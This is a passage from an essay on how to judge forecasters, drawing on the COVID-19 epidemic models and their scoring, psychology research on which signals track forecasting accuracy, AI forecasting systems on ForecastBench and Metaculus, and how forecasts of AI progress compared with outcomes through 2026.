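The most famous such warning was *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020. It estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. It called that scenario unlikely, since people would probably change their behaviour even without orders. It also projected deaths under several policies, and the table shows the two-year totals for Great Britain. The ranges reflect different thresholds at which the government would impose distancing, from 60 to 400 new intensive-care cases a week.

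| R₀ | No measures | Isolation of cases, household quarantine and general distancing | The same, plus school and university closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that the whole UK had officially counted 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) points out that Imperial had not specifically modelled the lockdown that Britain adopted. It would therefore be unfair for an admirer of the model to compare the death count with the third column, or for a critic to compare it with the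 second or fourth.

Readers could check the headline figure without the code. Report 9 states that 81 percent of people would be infected and that 0.9 percent of infections would be fatal, which gives roughly 470,000 deaths in a population of about 65 million. But readers could not check the policy scenarios this way, because those depended on thousands of lines of unpublished software. This troubled critics because many people credited the model with causing the lockdown.

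That autumn, Rice and colleagues wrote that Imperial had never released the original program. Its team instead worked with Microsoft and GitHub to recreate it as a public version called CovidSim. Chawla (2020) reported in June, in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, that software engineers had called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who had co-founded a service for re-running the code behind scientific papers, then independently reproduced Imperial's CovidSim results. The University of Cambridge reported that his numbers were mostly within 5 percent of the originals and that he had not reviewed the epidemiology. His check countered the suspicion that the published numbers resulted from a programming accident, but it came more than two months after the lockdown began, too late to inform the decision to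 impose it.

In Report 9's simulations, three months of case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 cut deaths by about half, but with school and university closures added, the reduction was only about 30 percent. Readers could see this anomaly in the report's tables but needed a working model to trace its cause. Rice and colleagues re-ran the simulation with the public version and separated the results by age. They found that closures suppressed the first wave, so most people were still susceptible when the measures ended. Infections then rose again among the young and spread to older people, who were no longer distancing.

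Rice and colleagues also found that the simulation matched actual deaths best with an R₀ between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than any value Imperial had considered. Imperial's report listed the R₀ values it assumed, so a reader could have challenged them in March. With 6.5 days between infections, an R₀ of 2.4 implies that cases double about every five days, but Rice and colleagues think they may have been doubling every three in early March. They don't regard the low value as a failure of the model, since better estimates were not yet available.

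However, a good fit found afterwards is weak evidence. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changes to other inputs could have matched the deaths too. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) reports a different simulation, in which several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but implied very different numbers of people infected and immune. Two modellers could therefore agree on the deaths so far but disagree about how much of the epidemic was still to come.

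Because the code was public, other researchers could also measure how much the model's projections depended on its 940 inputs. With advice from Imperial's team, they examined 60 inputs, narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most, and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios while varying the 19 together. In a scenario for which Report 9 gives 8,700 deaths, the runs averaged almost twice as many, and some combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. The inputs typically varied by about 20 percent around their averages, and the projected deaths by about 60 percent. Three inputs explained half the variation in deaths: how long people take to become infectious, how well distancing works, and how soon case isolation starts.

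Even these wider ranges did not capture the UK's actual deaths well in either scenario. The researchers had held R₀ and the policies fixed, and they could not vary the model's structure. So publication let outsiders reproduce the numbers and find out which assumptions mattered, but they still needed data on deaths and infections to judge whether those assumptions were right.

### IHME's falling curve

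IHME released its model ten days after Imperial's report, with more reassuring projections. Its first US projection was that daily deaths would peak on 15 April and total deaths would reach 81,114 by August (Nautilus, 2020). By early April, the projected total for the first wave had dropped to about 60,000. The US passed that figure before the end of April and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*.

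Schroeder, who has co-written work with IHME's director, Christopher Murray, argues that these numbers don't show the model was wrong. The heading on its website described the projections as "assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The modellers assumed that every state without strict measures would impose them within a week and keep them until 30 May, which did not happen. Schroeder adds that Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave. Scaled to the US population, that would be 36,000, so a projection of 60,000 deaths under strict measures was not absurd.

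But IHME did not present the model consistently. Murray said "We were willing to make a forecast", and IHME told hospitals on its website that they could use the numbers to prepare for the coming weeks. The White House cited the model to support a brief extension of distancing, far less than the model assumed. A reader who noticed that assumption would have understood that 60,000 was close to a best case.

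The condition also doesn't explain the model's short-range errors. Findl and Suárez report that actual deaths fell outside its 95 percent range for the next day about 70 percent of the time. People usually die weeks after being infected, so a governor's decision today can hardly affect tomorrow's deaths. The model also did badly in New York, which was under a stay-at-home order for most of the spring. The 27 March version gave a central estimate of 10,243 deaths in the state and an upper limit of 26,444, but 31,125 people had died there by 22 June.

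*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) criticised the model online in mid-April, while the 60,000 projection still stood. Quartz quotes the paper's description of it as "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". Another weakness was the model's symmetrical bell curve, which outsiders could test against places where deaths had already peaked. In Spain, for example, deaths were falling much more slowly than they had risen. As with Sam Wang's polling error in 2016, critics could find the fault before the final count because they had separate data on the assumption in question.

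IHME responded quickly, replacing its single bell curve on 17 April with a weighted combination of 13 whose peaks were two days apart. This allowed for a long decline and raised the projected deaths. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the team moved to a hybrid with a mechanistic component at the end of April, then also changed its method for fitting the death data in late May. Anyone judging IHME by its record that summer had to decide how relevant the first model's failures were to the third.

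### Scoring every week

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub let forecasters build comparable track records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set it up in April 2020. Each week, teams submitted predictions in a common format for the same places and dates, and the Hub archived them before the outcomes were known. Teams could use any information or code, so a team that kept its method secret could enter on the same terms as one that published everything.

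*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Twenty-eight models had enough forecasts to qualify, with 556,050 predictions in total for the states, several territories and the country as a whole. The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most teams made some assumption about future policy or behaviour.

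The Brier score doesn't suit a question like "how many people will die next week?", so the teams gave ranges. The penalty for a range is its width, plus an extra amount if the outcome falls outside it. For a 95 percent range, the extra amount is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. If a forecaster says 100 to 200 deaths and 210 people die, the penalty is 100 + 40 × 10, or 500. A more cautious forecast of 60 to 240 would be penalised only 180. The score that Cramer and colleagues used combines several ranges of different probabilities with the error of the central estimate.

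They compared every model with a baseline that predicts the same number of deaths as last week, with a spread based on past weekly changes. The table shows some of their results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states.

| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 50% range | Outcomes inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of submitted models | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
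| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline, and the worst had more than three times the baseline's error. IHME's later model also beat the baseline, but its forecast ranges were still much too narrow. The baseline was better calibrated than most of the other models, though it did not indicate whether deaths would rise or fall.

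The ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts each week, had the lowest error overall. It ranked first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75 percent of the time. No individual model was as dependable. Combining forecasts can cancel out their errors. For example, if one model predicts 100 deaths, another predicts 180, and 140 people die, both models are wrong but their average is exactly right. The CDC used the ensemble in its public communications.

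The type of model a team built was a poor predictor of how well it would perform. The best performers included both mechanistic models and models that mostly extended patterns in the data. Some teams added data on people's movements or demographics, but this did not guarantee accuracy. On this evidence, a health official choosing between models in 2021 would have learned more from six months of scores than from descriptions of the models' methods.

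Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than those one week ahead. For the two teams that consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead in all 50 states, the error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated how much deaths might rise. The baseline also got worse further ahead. Only 11 models had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, compared with 19 at four weeks, so modelling was more useful when the naive guess was less accurate.

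The forecasts were least reliable when officials most needed them. The models tended to predict too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it shrank. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80 percent of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95 percent ranges. Averaging the models did not remove this error because so many of them erred in the same direction.

Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring forecasters only on these turning points. Someone who predicts a surge every week will score well if we count only the weeks when a surge began. They also caution that errors were correlated across states and weeks, which makes it hard to compare models rigorously. Like forecasts of the 51 contests in a presidential election, half a million predictions about a few national waves provide much less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would.

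Deaths were also relatively easy to forecast. They follow infections by several weeks, so modellers can anticipate some of them from case reports, but there is no equally good early warning for the cases themselves. In its review of earlier comparisons between people and models, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reports that people predicted COVID-19 cases in Germany, Poland and the UK better than the models did, while the combined models predicted deaths better than the combined human forecasts. Human judgment may have helped more with cases because they depend on recent changes in behaviour that the models were slow to reflect.

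### Experts and the public

There were few public models at the start of the pandemic. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys in which specialists in disease modelling gave predictions between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues compared experts with the public. In April 2020 they asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 laypeople four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year. For each question, participants gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer.

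The table compares the experts with the quarter of laypeople who did best on a numeracy test.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Numerate laypeople whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 42% | 10% |
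| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 57% | 27% |

The experts were more accurate on every question, but they were badly overconfident. Ranges with a 75 percent chance of being right should have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, the numerate laypeople's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5. Expertise helped most with the fatality rates, where research already existed, and much less with the number of deaths, which depended on what the government and the public would do over the next eight months.

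These results warrant some caution. The researchers recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. Of the four outcomes, only the number of deaths was an official count. The other three relied on fatality rates that Imperial's team had estimated in October 2020, and the number of infections was the death count divided by one of those rates. The experts' answers may not have been independent of Imperial either. Their median of 9.5 deaths per 1,000 UK infections is close to the 9 per 1,000 that Imperial had published three weeks earlier.

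### What AI forecasters can borrow

Much of the Forecast Hub's procedure would work for AI forecasts. Organisers could ask every forecaster for probabilities on the same precisely defined questions, archive the answers, and score them against a simple extension of the current trend. They could also publish a combined forecast, which would protect users from one badly mistaken model, though not from an error most forecasters share.

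The Hub scored its entrants over 79 weeks in 55 places, so a poor model was usually identified within months. AI forecasters cannot get results that steadily. Benchmark scores and other short-range measures of AI progress can provide some frequent results, but the pandemic forecasts became much less accurate at longer range, so accuracy on these measures may not carry over to long-range AI forecasts.

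Epidemiologists also had a tested theory. They disagreed about the value of R₀ in March 2020, but they agreed on what it meant and could estimate it from the growth in cases. Later, they could check their models against antibody surveys. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how computing power and research effort turn into new abilities, or of how those abilities might lead to catastrophe. AI timeline models can also be very sensitive to their inputs, and researchers have fewer ways to find out which values are right.

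The confusion over IHME's condition could easily recur with conditional estimates about AI, such as Christiano's three-year figure. A forecaster who gives a conditional estimate can also state how likely the condition is. Unconditional predictions about the next few months would also help, because people could score them whether or not the condition is met.

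## Are forecasters who explain themselves more accurate, or only more convincing?

Six months of scores were enough to separate the good COVID-19 models from the bad ones. People choosing between AI forecasters seldom have such scores, but they often have reports and essays in which the forecasters explain their reasoning. Those explanations help people choose only if forecasters who explain themselves well also tend to be right. Psychologists have studied this in forecasting tournaments, where participants give both probabilities and reasons on questions that soon resolve.

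### Which signals go with accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein sorted the signals of forecasting skill into five families: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour (including written reasons), psychological traits, and expertise. They collected 89 correlations from 16 earlier works, then analysed 515 people who had forecast alone in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. They split each person's questions into two random halves and compared signals from one half with accuracy on the other.

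A positive correlation means that forecasters who do better on a signal tend to be more accurate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the signal tracks accuracy perfectly, and 0 that it is useless. If someone picks whichever of two random forecasters looks better on a signal, the chance of picking the more accurate one is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. This formula assumes that the signal and accuracy both follow bell curves. The last column of the table applies it to the Good Judgment Project results.

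| Signal | Earlier studies | Good Judgment Project | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.18 to 0.75 | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Mentioning comparable cases in written reasons | 0.18 to 0.32 | not tested | |
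| Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Education | 0.03 to 0.13 | −0.01 | 50% |
| Forecaster's own rating of their expertise | 0.09 | 0.00 | 50% |

The two columns of correlations are not independent, because several of the earlier studies also used Good Judgment Project data. The highest correlations for closeness to the crowd come from studies that measured it on the same questions as accuracy, which inflates the correlations.

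In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, credentials were a poor guide to accuracy, and fame was a worse one. Experts who were more in demand with governments, businesses and the media tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. A minister who picks the forecaster seen most often on television may therefore be selecting for overconfidence.

Past accuracy is the best signal of future accuracy, but it becomes less reliable over time. The 0.74 correlation comes from comparing random halves of the same set of questions. From one season of the Good Judgment Project to the next, forecasters' ranks correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found much the same in a later contest funded by the US government. Among 326 volunteers in 2018, accuracy on the first half of the questions to resolve correlated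 at 0.36 with accuracy on the second half. Among 547 paid participants in 2019, the correlation was 0.54.

Himmelstein and colleagues also found that a person's record becomes more informative than tests and questionnaires taken before the contest after only about 20 resolved questions. But until about 40 had resolved, the most useful part of the record was the number of forecasts a person had made, not their accuracy, partly because people who keep revising their forecasts tend to do better. After 80 questions, a person's record, test results and demographic details together explained between 34 and 57 percent of the variation in later accuracy, depending on how they scored the record.

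A decision-maker who combines many forecasts may have less need for the forecasters' track records. When the researchers gave all the 2018 forecasters equal weight, the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.271 on the doubled scale. Giving more weight to people who had done well on the tests and questionnaires lowered the score to 0.239. Also using past accuracy to set the weights lowered it only a little further, to 0.236.

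Tetlock's study of experts also provides some evidence on whether a record carries over to other subjects and longer ranges, as the minister in the opening example needs it to. The experts' calibration on short-range questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-range ones, and their calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. So a forecaster's record on elections and wars is some guide to their accuracy on an unfamiliar subject. But all of Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics, and human-level AI has less in common with an election than one country's politics has with another's.

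### Agreement as a substitute for results

Closeness to the crowd is an attractive measure for AI forecasts because researchers can calculate it before the outcome is known. If the crowd's probability is correct, a forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the crowd's by exactly the squared difference between their probabilities. In one earlier analysis that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, researchers measured this distance on 30 questions. When they compared pairs of forecasters, the one closer to the crowd was more accurate on other questions about 65 percent of the time.

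Atanasov and Himmelstein expect agreement with peers to be the most valuable signal in a public tournament on existential risk, where many questions won't resolve for decades. They rank behaviour second, and rate past accuracy and most credentials low.

Judging forecasters by how closely they agree with the crowd works only if the crowd is roughly right, which researchers have confirmed mainly for short-range questions on politics and economics. If the crowd gives some AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance and the evidence best supports 30 percent, a forecaster who says 25 percent will be rated among the least skilled. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that agreement is a poor way to identify accurate people with unusual views. It is better for finding a small group that forecasts as well as a large crowd.

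### What accurate forecasters write

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues (2022) measured features of tournament forecasters' written reasons and compared them with how far each forecaster beat the consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein give these correlations from the two studies, where positive figures again mean better accuracy.

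| Feature of the written reasons | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a class of comparable cases | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighs opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Cites more sources | | 0.25 |
| Gives several reasons for one conclusion | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Is longer | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Uses tentative language | 0.17 | |
| Dwells on the past | 0.13 | |
| Dwells on the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

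People who explain themselves well are somewhat more accurate. But a reader who chose between two forecasters using even the strongest feature, which has a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, would pick the better one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent using past accuracy. The features overlap, because longer explanations have more room for sources and counterarguments, so a reader can't add their correlations together.

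The kind of explanation matters more than its length. Accurate forecasters tended to write about what had happened in similar cases, while less accurate ones wrote more about what was going to happen. Many essays on AI timelines mostly describe the future. That may be unavoidable when there are few similar cases, but a vivid description is not a sign of skill.

Some of these signs also mean different things in different fields. Zong and colleagues (2020) found that uncertain language was associated with more accurate forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, but with less accurate forecasts of company earnings. A focus on the future was associated with lower accuracy in both. No one has enough resolved forecasts about AI with written reasons to know whether hedging in such forecasts reflects good judgment or a lack of knowledge.

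A signal can also stop working once people know about it. In his 2005 study, Tetlock distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. The foxes were clearly better calibrated. But in the Good Judgment Project, answers to a fox–hedgehog questionnaire were almost unrelated to accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that people may have learned which answers make them look good. Forecasters could also learn to add base rates and counterarguments to their reports to look good, and a language model can now add them in seconds.

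### Answering for reasons or for results

These correlations don't show whether having to explain a forecast makes it better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. In a ten-month tournament, they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for how well they reasoned, how accurate they were, both, or neither.

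Every kind of accountability improved accuracy, but holding forecasters accountable for results improved it more than holding them accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months. Answering for results forces forecasters to notice when a good-looking rule doesn't work, whereas they could keep following it if they answered only for their reasoning.

However, the forecasters judged on their reasoning were more useful to others, as observers who read their explanations made more accurate forecasts of their own. The group judged on both reasoning and results was more accurate than the group judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than the group judged only on results. So explanations may mainly benefit their readers, who can use a fact or comparison from them even if they reject the conclusion. Organisers can still get this benefit for long-range AI questions,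 where nobody can yet be judged on results.

### When an explanation misleads

Details can also make a forecast more believable when they should make it less so. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), partly with professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first, but the second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average.

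"Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than a second group gave to the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe, but the two events together can't be more likely than one of them. The mistake grows as a scenario gets longer. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 33 percent chance, though a reader may find it more convincing with every step. A forecaster can avoid this by giving the probability of the general outcome and presenting the detailed story as one way it might happen.

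Openness about a quantitative model has limits too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's factors and their weights, while others saw only its prediction. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't make better use of its predictions, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

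Those participants were ordinary users with little time. The critics who found the flaws in Sam Wang's polling model and in FiveThirtyEight's simulations were specialists who knew what to test. A published model is therefore more useful to a decision-maker who can find such a specialist than to one who tries to inspect it alone. Reasons also don't always persuade people who know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the XPT rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, yet superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed widely about AI when the tournament ended.

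### Trust after a forecast fails

Readers also judge forecasters by results, but not always sensibly. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 498 people from US swing states each went through ten simulated presidential elections. Before each one, they saw a forecast on a realistic website. Afterwards they learned who had won, rated the forecast's accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and chose which site to use next time. The sites differed only in how they displayed the forecast.

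The forecasts were all of similar quality by design, so no site deserved more trust than another, but participants still developed clear preferences. By the end of the largest experiment, 44 percent were choosing a plain text summary, such as a candidate winning "85 in 100 outcomes", and 37 percent a chart made of 100 dots. Only 18 percent chose shaded bars that showed the likely range of electoral votes. In another experiment, two-thirds preferred the dots to an animation of falling balls that showed how the uncertainty arose, so showing more of the method did not make a forecast more popular.

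Participants trusted a site more after the favourite won. For the shaded bars, the rating was about a third of a point higher than after the favourite lost. Everyone saw the favourite lose in two of the ten elections. The forecast probabilities implied an average of 2.5 upsets, so two were no reason to doubt the forecasts. Participants also tended to trust forecasts more when their own candidate was ahead. Yang and colleagues tried marking the actual result on the forecast's range of possible outcomes to show that the forecast had allowed for it, but this made little or no difference.

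AI forecasters face the same problem. When a forecaster gives a milestone a 20 percent chance, many readers will think the forecaster was wrong if it happens and right if it doesn't, although either outcome reveals little about the forecaster. Scoring many forecasts together addresses this better than explaining each miss.

### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers can use AI forecasting systems to study accuracy and explanation together, because these systems can answer hundreds of questions in a week and write reasons for every answer. ForecastBench ranks a new system provisionally after at least 225 questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it enters. A person who forecast only presidential elections would need 900 years to get as many results, though questions drawn from the same economic or conflict data are less independent than that comparison implies.

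ForecastBench's main leaderboard has two kinds of questions. Software generates some from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

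The comparison is indirect. The Institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024. Its earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, explains that those superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. If the adjustment is slightly off, the ranking is too. The superforecasters' adjusted score had not changed since July 2024, but Dominus noticed that their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the benchmark's scale had changed.

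Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It argues that an AI system that follows market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, and gives a case in which superforecasters rightly ignored news that had not come from the Federal Reserve. The company also has not found AI systems equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

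Metaculus avoids the adjustment problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with ten leading bots chosen by their scores on other questions. For each question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by 100. It then averages the results over all the questions. The right-hand column converts that average back into a ratio, a conversion that is exact only for yes-or-no questions.

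| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer one. The professionals' summer lead was far too small to distinguish from luck. They did better as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot. The summer results also support choosing forecasters by their records, because the ten leading bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

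AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on 22 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September.

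Earlier announcements of parity deserve less weight because they came from tests on questions that had already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in such a test. These tests give developers immediate results, but a system can learn an outcome from its training data or from a web page updated after the forecast date. AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. A system exactly as good as the superforecasters could gain that advantage if leaks revealed the answers to 3 percent of the questions. The developers did find leaked information in 1.65 percent of search results, and their live test covered only 64 questions. The live contests of 2026 are much stronger evidence, even though they found about the same level of performance for the best systems.

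### Do the systems' reasons help?

Metaculus also runs its own bots, each built on a different language model or search tool but following the same instructions. Before giving a probability, they must write down what would happen if nothing changed, a way the event might happen and a way it might not. In the spring of 2026 there were 65 of these bots, and the best scored 11.3 points above their average. Since they all explained their forecasts in the same format, knowing the format is little help in deciding which bot to trust.

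Reasoning for longer did seem to help. Metaculus entered eight models in two versions each, and the version that reasoned more before answering scored higher in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference, this would happen once in 256 tries if the pairs were independent, and somewhat more often here because all the bots answered the same questions. This is better evidence than a correlation between people, since each pair used the same model. But a reader sees only the reasons a system writes down, which may not be the reasoning that produced its forecast, as with Muehlhauser's table of animal species.

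Anyone can now begin to compare forecasters' reasons with their results. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, lists reasons from three AI forecasting systems beside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community. The group keeps resolved and cancelled questions on the page so that nobody can drop the failures. With enough resolved questions, researchers could show some readers only the probabilities and others the reasons as well, then see which group is better at choosing the more accurate system.

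## How well have forecasts of AI progress done so far?

AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 was faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups with the results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

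Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he also scored his own forecasts. The table shows his main examples. One uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
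|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
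| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark scores can multiply rather than rise by a fixed amount. If a score has just doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a comparable gain starting from 10 percent would take it to 20, but many people would guess 12.

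Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. But his estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure than his finding that progress was fast. The groups did not all answer the same questions. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, while company leaders mostly made predictions in public statements. Todd is also lenient about the leaders' deadlines, writing that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

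The leaders look much worse on a stricter count. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked only one correct. The misses included predictions for 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (AI would write 90 percent of code), Sam Altman of OpenAI (AI agents would join the workforce) and Elon Musk (AI would be smarter than any human). This count treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's treats it as only a little optimistic. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than the leaders' typical ones.

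Most of the questions in Todd's table also depend on a single trend, so they are far from independent tests. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the XPT's resolved questions, which covered other risks as well as AI.

### A year of forecasts on the same questions

A survey by the publication AI Digest avoids some of these problems, because everyone answered the same questions about what would happen by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through social media or a newsletter. They were not a representative sample of opinion, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

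The last column of the table uses the ranges some participants gave, each meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the result.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
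| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
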